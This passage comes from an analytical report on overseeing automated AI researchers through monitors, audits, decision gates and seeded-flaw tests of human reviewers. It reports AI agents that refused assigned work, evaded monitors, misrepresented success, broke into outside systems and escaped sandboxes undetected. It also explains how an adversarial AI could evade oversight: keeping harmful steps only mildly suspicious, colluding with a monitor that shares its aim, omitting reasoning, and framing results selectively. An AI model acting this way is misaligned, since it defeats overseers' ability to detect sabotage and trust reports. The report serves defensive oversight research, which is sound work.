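The overseers can cut false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor then flags fewer harmful steps too. A standard model from signal-detection theory shows the trade-off. It assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful steps each follow a bell curve of the same width. If the curves are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, the monitor has the 80% and 5% rates used above, and other thresholds give these results for the project with 100,000 steps:

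| False-alarm probability | Harmful steps flagged | Flags in total | Harmful steps people see with 50 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | about 5,000 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 56% | about 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 27% | about 100 | 0.67 |
| 0.05% | 21% | about 51 | 1.03 |
| 0.01% | 11% | about 11 | 0.54 |

The best of these thresholds produces about as many flags as people can read. Ranking all steps by score and auditing the top 50 has the same effect, without overseers having to choose a threshold. In this model, ranking raises the number of harmful steps that people see from 0.04 to about 1. In the thousand-step project, where people can already read nearly every flag, it raises that number only from 3.7 to just under 4.

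A monitor that catches 80% of harmful steps in a test may catch 21% in use, because humans can audit only the 50 highest-scoring steps out of 100,000. Ranking can also work less well than random selection. If an adversarial researcher keeps its harmful steps only mildly suspicious, they never reach the top 50, whereas choosing at random from the flagged steps would give each a 1% chance of being audited. It makes sense to use most of the audits on the highest-scoring steps and a few on steps chosen at random from the lower-scoring flags.

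More ordinary misconduct also takes reviewers' attention away from sabotage. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe monitor evasion in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions and severe misrepresentation of success in about another 2%. Some agents falsely claimed approval from review agents. If 2% of the steps in the larger project involved conduct like this, the monitor could correctly flag 2,000 steps, and reviewers would still have to find the five acts of sabotage among them.

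### Flags and reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of those, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who take the figures from two company documents. The number of human reviews comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development says that one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged. Together the figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on that platform, of which people read no more than about one in a million.

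Other models filter and summarise the flags before a person sees them, and they pass on about one in 2,000. If they chose at random, a flagged act of sabotage would have a 0.05% chance of reaching a human reader. They presumably do much better, but there is little evidence of how much. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps".

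The same paper infers from OpenAI's *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* (March 2026) that 0.001–0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding trajectories, or sequences of agent actions, were sent for review. The two companies' percentages are not strictly comparable because they are based on different units and different systems.

Fifty reviews a week might be enough if a monitor were extremely accurate at the very top of its scale. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how much harmful activity those 50 reviews would include, and the companies' tests don't establish this. GovAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitoring on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. Such a test measures f only for the attacks somebody thought to construct, and it gives no information about activity that never reaches the monitor.

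### Activity that no monitor reads

Gaps in coverage are hard to notice because missing records don't trigger alerts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap. A setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of flagged traffic. When Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed in that period, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from the company's own teams. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, as Webull reports, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The chats involved people rather than research agents, but anyone who watched only the number of flags would have mistaken the missing records for a lack of dangerous traffic.

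In March 2026 a METR staff member also found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, after spending three weeks testing some of it. One flaw could make the system misclassify agent traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* to argue that independent evaluators need access like that of employees, and should check whether monitors cover consequential activity, whether the flags are reliable, and whether the right people review them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations this kind of access.

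Monitoring 95% of steps gives little protection if an adversarial AI researcher can move its harmful work into the other 5%. Decision gates partly address this problem in a way that continuous monitoring does not. Before approving a result, reviewers can require a monitor's score for every step that contributed to it and treat a missing score as a reason to refuse.

### Reviews that come too late

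In September 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had contacted a chatbot outside the company. According to OpenAI's incident report, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the review began, so a reviewer with the authority to pause the run before investigating might have saved hours, compared with minutes for a faster monitor.

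The same paper reports that reviews at Anthropic almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. A run in Chen and colleagues' pipeline lasts at most 48 hours, so a review on that schedule could come after the run had ended.

Some cases took far longer to detect because nobody was looking. According to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, an April 2026 incident in Anthropic's evaluations went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Its first search missed an incident from January, which was not discovered until August. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

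Waiting times grow sharply as reviewers approach their capacity. Suppose a team can read 50 flags a week on average. In the simplest queueing model, where flags arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average wait before a review begins is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)),

where λ is the number of flags arriving per week and μ the number that the team can read. With 40 flags a week, the wait is about half a day. With 49 it is almost a week, and above 50 the backlog grows until someone discards flags or adds reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues describe the extreme case, an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear, although they expect that a company could speed up its reviews in an emergency.

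Work stops at a decision gate, so a slow review delays the research, but the result can't be used in the meantime. This is true only if the gate blocks the work until it is approved. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the rejected work from running.

Steps that do damage as soon as they run, such as sending data out of the company, can't wait for a gate and need a monitor that acts immediately. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one cyber evaluation acted against real people. AISI made real-time monitoring one of its conditions for resuming them. Pistillo and colleagues report that existing monitors that can block an agent generally stop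 only a single action, after which the agent can keep looking for another way.

### Which model should do the monitoring?

A monitor can't flag harm it doesn't recognize. A weak model may notice that an agent deleted a log file but miss that a small change in the training data makes the honesty score meaningless. A stronger model would be more likely to catch this. But the strongest models are the untrusted ones, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that a monitor may share blind spots with the agents it oversees or even collude with them.

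Suppose a weak but trusted monitor flags 50% of subtle harmful steps, while a strong one flags 90% if it is honest and none if it shares the researcher's hidden aim. The strong monitor then flags more of these steps on average as long as the chance that it shares the aim is below 44%. Most companies would put that chance far lower for their own models, so the strong monitor seems to be the better choice.

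Even if a company is 99% sure that a model has no hidden aim, that does not justify using the model as both researcher and monitor. The monitor only has to work when the researcher is adversarial, so the relevant probability is that the monitor shares the researcher's hidden aim, given that the researcher has one. If the same model does both jobs, whatever gave the researcher its aim has probably given it to the monitor too, and this probability could be close to 100%. Two copies might still fail to cooperate, but that is a poor safeguard. Using a monitor with a different training history, ideally from another developer, lowers the probability even if that monitor is no more trustworthy in general.

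The same reasoning applies to innocent blind spots. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful steps and their misses are independent, only 4% of harmful steps get past both. If they miss the same steps, the second monitor catches no more of them and only adds false alarms. If each monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, sending on every step that either one flags raises the combined chance to almost 10%, so each flag is less likely to be reviewed.

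Overseers can still make some use of a strong, untrusted monitor. People can check the record of any step it flags, so its flags are useful even though it may be adversarial. If it doesn't flag a step, that is weak evidence that the step is safe. It could also use up the audit budget by flagging harmless work, so overseers should cap the number of audits its flags can trigger.

At this scale, even independent investigators rely on models they can't fully trust. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in and had to delegate substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

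### What the monitor can read

Even the best monitor is limited by the evidence it receives. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. For a research agent, the main evidence is its actions, such as commands and code edits, and its visible reasoning, which is the text many models write to work through a problem before they act.

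Visible reasoning is especially valuable in research because a harmful step can look like an ordinary choice. For example, dropping questions from the honesty test might be legitimate data cleaning, and the code alone may not show why the AI did it. Research covered in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) suggests that monitoring can fail in cases like this, where the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

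AISI has been tracking this evidence in its tests of models before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is that the model needs to write its reasoning down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Many of the decisions that could spoil an experiment probably take less thought than that, so an agent might make them without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

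Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models omit content in normal use.

Monitors that see only actions also did worse against newer models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, in simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain an agent. In the weakest sandbox, the model escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This is somewhat reassuring, because elaborate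 sabotage would probably leave more evidence than a single misleading choice.

Training can also make a model's visible reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a company rewards a model partly for what its reasoning contains, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and leave out whatever would lower its reward. According to Webull, Anthropic estimates that reasoning text accidentally leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of training episodes for two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

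Monitoring is still useful today. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) is a report based partly on 25 interviews with experts. In a personal view that accompanied it, Taylor calls current oversight "pretty decent" and thinks people can usually catch an AI that deliberately does something bad, for example by reading its reasoning. Taylor also suspects that the problem will get harder, since future models will be more capable of subversion and will do work that people find harder to follow. On AISI's evidence, the December models had already moved some way in that direction. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors that read both actions and reasoning as a core part of oversight.

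Overseers can measure how much their monitor depends on visible reasoning by having it score the same steps with and without that reasoning. If most of the flags disappear when the reasoning is removed, the monitor will become much less useful once the reasoning stops being informative.

### Audits of steps without flags

When people review flagged steps, they learn how many are false alarms but not which harmful steps the monitor missed. A monitor that flags only blatant misconduct and misses every subtle act of sabotage would raise few false alarms. To find out what it misses, people have to review steps it did not flag.

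Manual review can catch problems that were missed earlier. Webull describes a case from Anthropic's alignment research in which Claude agents refused to do parts of an assigned task. The people running the project didn't notice until a manual review three days later.

Suppose the overseers of the thousand-step project use 40 of the 50 audits on the 54 flagged steps and ten on a random sample of the 946 unflagged steps. On average, they will audit about 3.0 of the harmful flagged steps, compared with 3.7 if they used all 50 audits on flagged steps. They will also have about a 1% chance of auditing the one harmful step that the monitor missed. Splitting the audits this way is therefore worse for catching sabotage.

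The random audits are useful for checking the monitor. Each of the ten represents about 95 unflagged steps, so finding one harmful step would suggest that the monitor had missed about 95. That estimate is extremely rough, but finding even one is strong evidence that the monitor is missing many, because if it had missed only one, the audits would have had only a 1% chance of including it.

A clean result proves much less, because if n random audits find nothing, people can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. Ten clean audits in each of 30 similar projects would still be compatible with harm in 1% of unflagged steps, which is nine or ten steps per project. Lowering that limit to one step per project would take more than 2,800 clean audits in total. Jarmak illustrates the difficulty with 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A sample of 100 with the same proportion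 of defects contains two, so one miss by an automated grader changes its measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Measuring misses is much quicker with seeded flaws, because people know exactly how many there are. Testing the monitor on cases that people have already found is also quicker. When AISI built a monitor for cheating in its evaluations, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Both methods cover only the kinds of harm that people have imagined or noticed, while a random sample of unflagged work is not limited to those kinds.

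The sample of unflagged steps should include those with the lowest scores, because a successful saboteur's steps may look ordinary to the monitor. It should not concentrate on steps just below the threshold, where honest borderline cases collect. If the overseers sample some score ranges more heavily than others, they have to weight the results accordingly, or they will misjudge the overall miss rate. If even one unflagged step turns out to be harmful, they should hold the next gate and have a different monitor reread the whole log.

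## How well people at the gate catch bad steps

Even when a monitor selects a harmful step for review, a person still has to see what is wrong with it. In the largest test of this published by a leading AI company, which involved coding agents, most people failed.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In auto mode, a classifier model blocks commands it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

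The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

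The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
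| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers would have stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that this classifier let through, so they would have added very little as a second check. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that were hard for the classifier also seem to have been hard for people, though six is a small number to reason from.

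Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This high rate doesn't necessarily mean they review carelessly, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. How users avoid the prompts is more revealing. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

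### From a permission prompt to a research gate

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wiped database wouldn't have hurt them. Developers with something to lose might check more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

Answering a permission prompt is also much quicker than judging research. The prompt interrupts someone doing other work, while a reviewer at a results gate has time set aside and an explicit duty to look for problems. But the reviewer's task is harder, because sabotaged research can look like an ordinary choice, whereas the command the testers saw was visibly dangerous. Extra time should raise the detection rate and subtlety should lower it, so 13.6% could be too low or too high as an estimate for a research gate.

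Anthropic's usage data provides some evidence that the form of the request matters. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. These plans are close to what people see at a plan gate, and users evidently read them. However, users often reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% rate measures engagement and is little evidence of whether they would notice sabotage.

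The company was also arguing for a product change, and every comparison it published favours auto mode. Its article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A second comparison covered real sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

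None of these doubts is big enough to account for the gap between 14% and 89%, but they make it unsafe to apply either number to a research gate. If reviewers there performed as poorly as the testers, the monitoring chain in the earlier example would catch about one harmful step in ten instead of one in two.

### Rare targets

Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiredness can't fully explain the approvals. The rarity of dangerous prompts probably contributed, since each tester saw only one among many harmless ones.

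People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The experiment that established it simulated a baggage check, and reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more even when one image in ten contains a target, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

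Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening queue, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read contained cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, and none reported noticing that a case didn't belong. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

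The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were visible. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The comparison isn't clean, because a clinic differs from a laboratory in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues explain that a cleaner comparison is impossible because staff in a real clinic would know at once that something was wrong if half the patients had cancer. The sample was also small, and 15 misses out of 50 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 18% to 45%.

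The leading model that Caruso and colleagues describe explains this effect of rarity through two thresholds, one for how much evidence searchers need to call something a target and one for how long they look before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence. They also answer "nothing there" sooner and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They can mostly still tell a target from a harmless object when they examine it, but they have become reluctant to raise an alarm. That reluctance is sensible in everyday life, where a suspicion about something very rare is usually wrong.

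The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists the remedies that researchers have tried. Showing searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't eliminate the effect, and neither did dividing the image into two stages or making people wait before answering. Filming the searchers improved their detection overall but left the effect as large as before. Studies of adding a second reader have had conflicting results. A research gate that only keeps the "approve" button inactive for ten minutes would probably do little to reduce the effect.

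One reason to expect a weaker effect at research gates is that feedback there can be slow. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments, including some on road hazards and diseased blood cells, in which rarity made people reluctant to report a target only if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. When nearly every image is empty, that feedback keeps confirming that "nothing there" is the correct answer. A developer who approves a command and watches it run without trouble gets similar feedback all day, but a person who approves a research result may hear nothing about it for months.

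The X-ray findings also may not apply to research logs. Finding a sabotaged experiment involves reasoning about code and statistics, and nobody has measured the low-prevalence effect on that kind of task. If the effect does carry over, overseers have another reason to have a monitor select the steps that people review. In the thousand-step project, 0.5% of all steps were harmful, compared with about 7% of flagged steps, so a person who reviews flagged steps has some reason to expect harm.

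That benefit disappears when almost all flagged steps are false alarms. In the project with 100,000 steps, only 0.08% of the flagged steps were harmful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game whose players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared. Similarly, reviewers who regularly find sloppy statistics may still overlook a tampered evaluation if they have never seen one.

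### Fatigue, automation bias and lost skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings together research on several other ways supervision fails. Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and they become complacent about automation in general.

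These failures need different remedies. Shorter shifts and rotation can help a tired reviewer, but a rested one may still defer to an agent that seems to know more about the subject. Anthropic's experiment can't show what caused the fall from 17% to 5%. It looks like fatigue, but testers late in a session had also seen many more harmless prompts, which would have taught them that dangerous ones were rare.

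Reviewers' skills can also decline over months. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them, citing evidence of declining skill and less critical thinking among people who rely heavily on AI. Their paper is a position paper, and much of the evidence comes from tasks such as writing essays or using chatbots, so it gives reason to worry about research reviewers but is a weak basis for estimating how much skill they would lose. A company that tests its reviewers once can't assume that they will do as well a year later, when agents have taken over the work that built their skills.

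### How developers review what agents produce

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs. Most put their effort into the start of a task, when they wrote instructions and agreed a plan with the agent, and the end, when they reviewed its output. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never chose to read its reasoning as it worked.

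The developers reviewed the agent's code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code and understood it only superficially. When they asked the agent to fix one fault, they had to check everything again because the agent might have changed other parts.

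They took shortcuts to cope. Several assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. They skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar, and one developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar.

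Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, not as laziness. Many of the shortcuts work reasonably well against honest mistakes, because a good test suite catches a lot of bugs. They are much weaker against an adversarial researcher, since the agent under review produces the plan, the summary and often the tests. Agreement between two agents is also poor evidence if both run on the same model. One of the monitors in Chen and colleagues' pipeline compares the plan with the code, a check that these developers skipped.

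Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were weaker and mostly did small tasks. The study shows that these habits exist but not how common they are. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper doesn't independently confirm the findings, because it cites the interviews and shares an author, Samir Passi, with the study. Longer tasks and faster agents have probably made the shortcuts more tempting since the interviews.

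### Planting flaws to measure reviewers

To measure how well a particular group of reviewers does, an overseer can plant known defects, called seeded flaws, in the work they review and count how many they find. The mammogram study and Anthropic's experiment with the testers both used this method.

Other fields routinely test people with planted cases. Pistillo and colleagues give two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions. According to Becker and colleagues, an airport screener who spots the false weapon learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls below the standard has to go back for training.

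In the thousand-step project, someone outside the review team could write a change that quietly removes the hardest questions from the honesty test, and insert it among the genuine steps. A private register would record its location. If a reviewer rejected the change, the organisers would tell them it was planted. If the reviewer approved it, the organisers would have to withdraw it before any result depended on it. Evans and colleagues similarly kept their planted cases out of the hospital's official readings.

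Planting a flaw directly in the review queue tests the reviewers alone. If the flaw is in the raw log instead, the test covers the monitor and the reviewers together, and the organisers can't tell from a poor result which of them failed. The organisers also need harmless controls, as in the mammogram study, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many honest errors remain. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted flaws, they are catching about 60%. If they also find 12 honest errors in the same work, there were probably about 20, so about eight remain. This estimate assumes that the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the honest errors, which is reasonable for ordinary bugs if the planted ones are copies of past bugs, but not for sabotage.

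Chan and colleagues propose a more ambitious version called oversight red-teaming. A company would instruct a model to subvert a research project, for example by sabotaging experiments or manipulating evaluation results. The company would then report the percentage of these subversive actions that its oversight detected, overall and for each type of task. This tests oversight against an active opponent instead of a fixed defect. It is harder to run because the company needs a closed copy of its research environment to prevent real damage, and both the model and the reviewers may behave differently there. The result would show how well oversight detects attempted sabotage, but not how likely a model is to attempt it.

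The same paper suggests checking what share of finished work turned out to be defective, and comparing work that received more oversight with work that received less. This method doesn't require planting defects, but it counts only the defects that somebody eventually finds, which may not include competent sabotage.

### How much a perfect score proves

The 3/n rule for clean audits also applies to seeded flaws. If reviewers catch all 300 flaws in a test, the organisers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for flaws of that kind is below about 1%, because reviewers who missed 1% would get a perfect score only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). One miss raises the upper bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. If the test has only 20 flaws, the upper bound is 14% even with a perfect score.

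It takes far fewer trials to show that reviewers are bad than to show that they are good. If a company planted 20 flaws and its reviewers were as weak as Anthropic's testers, they would find about three, and the company would know immediately that it had a problem. A small test is therefore worth running even if the company can't run a large one.

A large test takes a long time if reviewers are scarce. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts a week. If Anthropic added one planted transcript for every ten of these, it would take 60 weeks to reach 300 planted transcripts. Planted cases would then make up about 9% of what reviewers saw, which is probably far more than the share of genuine sabotage, and reviewers who keep finding things stay alert. At the 1% rate of the mammogram study, the planted cases would change reviewers' expectations much less, but reaching 300 would take more than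 eleven years.

A permanent programme avoids part of this dilemma. If planting flaws makes reviewers more alert, the company can keep planting them, so that it measures reviewers under their real working conditions. It could also combine results from several projects, though an average can hide a weak reviewer. If ten people each catch all of their 30 flaws, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1% for the group but still about 10% for each person. The trials also have to be reasonably distinct, because showing reviewers the same ten flaws 30 times each would mostly test their memory.

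### Flaws that don't look like the planted ones

Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with seeded flaws plausibly overstate how well reviewers catch flaws in real use, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted mammogram, but a planted mammogram is easier to disguise than a planted research step. For example, a reviewer who knows the project may notice a code change that no one on the team had any reason to make. Organisers can check for this by asking reviewers afterwards which steps they thought had been planted, and scoring those steps separately.

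The more serious limit is that one can learn little from a test about kinds of flaw it doesn't contain. Becker and colleagues tested this directly with students who searched for two rare targets, the letters T and O, among similar-looking shapes. When all the extra planted targets were one letter, the students became better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. In an eye-tracking follow-up, most of the planted targets were one letter, and the students tended to look first at shapes that resembled it.

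Letters on a screen are very different from research sabotage, but the result suggests that a programme that mostly plants leaked test questions will teach reviewers to look for those. Their scores will rise, but they may be no better at noticing a biased choice of baseline. An adversarial researcher may use kinds of sabotage that the organisers didn't think of, and the bound of 1% doesn't apply to sabotage unlike anything in the test.

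Organisers can reduce the problem by changing the flaws often and having people from outside the project write them. They should also report results separately for each type of flaw, because a single detection rate depends heavily on the mix of types. If reviewers catch 95% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones, their overall rate is about 88% on a test with nine obvious flaws for every subtle one, and about 58% on a test with equal numbers.

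Seeded flaws may also be no better than simpler measures at making reviewers more alert. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into the workload improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested in an earlier series of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare targets, and they also produced more false alarms. The stronger argument for planting flaws is that the company can measure how often reviewers catch them, which it otherwise couldn't do.

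### Safety reviewers whom nobody has tested in public

No AI company had published such a test of its human safety reviewers by November 2026. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research found that no comparable test of the people who review the monitors' flags had "yet been run or publicly shared". A company may have run one without publishing the result. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

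The automated part of the chain has had more scrutiny. Apollo planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions to test Anthropic's auto mode, and later tested OpenAI's equivalent. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier in response, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo does this kind of testing for AI companies and presumably wants more of it, but companies could easily answer its criticism by publishing a result. Anthropic has already run a test with more than a thousand people, but they were hired testers approving routine commands. No score has been published for the staff who judge its monitors' flags.

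Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards body to write a transparency standard with two such measurements. One is the share of flaws planted across all agent activity that get past both monitors and human reviewers. The other covers decisions that a company reserves for people, such as approving a large training run. The company would plant flawed proposals from AI agents among the genuine ones and report how many its decision-makers overrule. Companies would send the results to the government, include them in the safety reports that existing or proposed laws require, or both.

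Chan and colleagues want companies to start measuring their oversight and governments to support the effort, but they expect companies with good detection rates to be the most likely to publish them. A legal duty to report would help correct this bias, but a company could still get a good score by planting flaws that are easy to catch, so someone outside the company has to choose the flaws. Pistillo and colleagues propose that independent assessors examine what companies report. Those assessors could also write the flaws, if they know the research well enough to make them convincing.

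## How the researcher's framing of results sways approval

Seeded flaws test whether reviewers notice a bad step when it is shown to them. At the results and release gates, though, reviewers mostly read a report written by the automated researcher. The researcher also chose the experiments, the metrics and what to leave out, so its framing can mislead reviewers even if every sentence in the report is true.

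Suppose the researcher in the thousand-step project tests its honesty method on eight benchmarks and sees an improvement on three. It could describe those three in detail, put the other five in an appendix and call the overall result encouraging. Nothing in the report would be false, but many reviewers would overestimate the method.

Some oversight tools rely on reports too. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a dashboard for overseeing FARS, a system that does research and writes papers without human help. The dashboard maps 103 of those papers by topic, automated review score and recurring weakness, so that people can decide which to read closely. It uses the papers and their reviews, and Pal and Mueller note that it doesn't validate scientific claims. People would have little reason to look further into a misleading paper with a good review score.

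### Persuading a reviewer who reasons correctly

Framing can sway even a reviewer who reasons correctly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and a judge who knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction. To apply the paper's numbers to a decision gate, suppose 30% of the results that reach the gate are sound, the reviewer knows this, and the reviewer approves any result that is at least 50% likely to be sound. The researcher wants approval whether or not the result is sound.

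The reviewer rejects everything if there is no evidence, and approves only the 30% of results that are sound if the test is perfect. The researcher gets the most approvals with a lenient test that passes every sound result and 3/7 of the unsound ones. Out of 100 results, 30 sound and 30 unsound ones then pass, so a result that passes has a 50% chance of being sound. That is just enough for the reviewer to approve all 60.

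The reviewer knows that the test is lenient and why the researcher chose it. A pass still raises the chance that a result is sound from 30% to 50%. But using the test doesn't increase the number of correct decisions. Rejecting all 100 results would be right for 70 of them, and following the test would also be right for 70, with 30 correct approvals and 40 correct rejections.

A more demanding reviewer is harder to exploit. If a share p of results is sound and the reviewer requires a confidence of t, where t is higher than p, the most approvals the researcher can win is p/t. With p at 30%, that gives:

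| Confidence the reviewer requires | Results approved | Approved although unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 75% | 40% | 10% |
| 90% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 30.3% | 0.3% |

How confident a reviewer should be before approving a result depends on how the harm of approving an unsound result compares with the benefit of approving a sound one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the reviewer should require at least a 90% probability that the result is sound.

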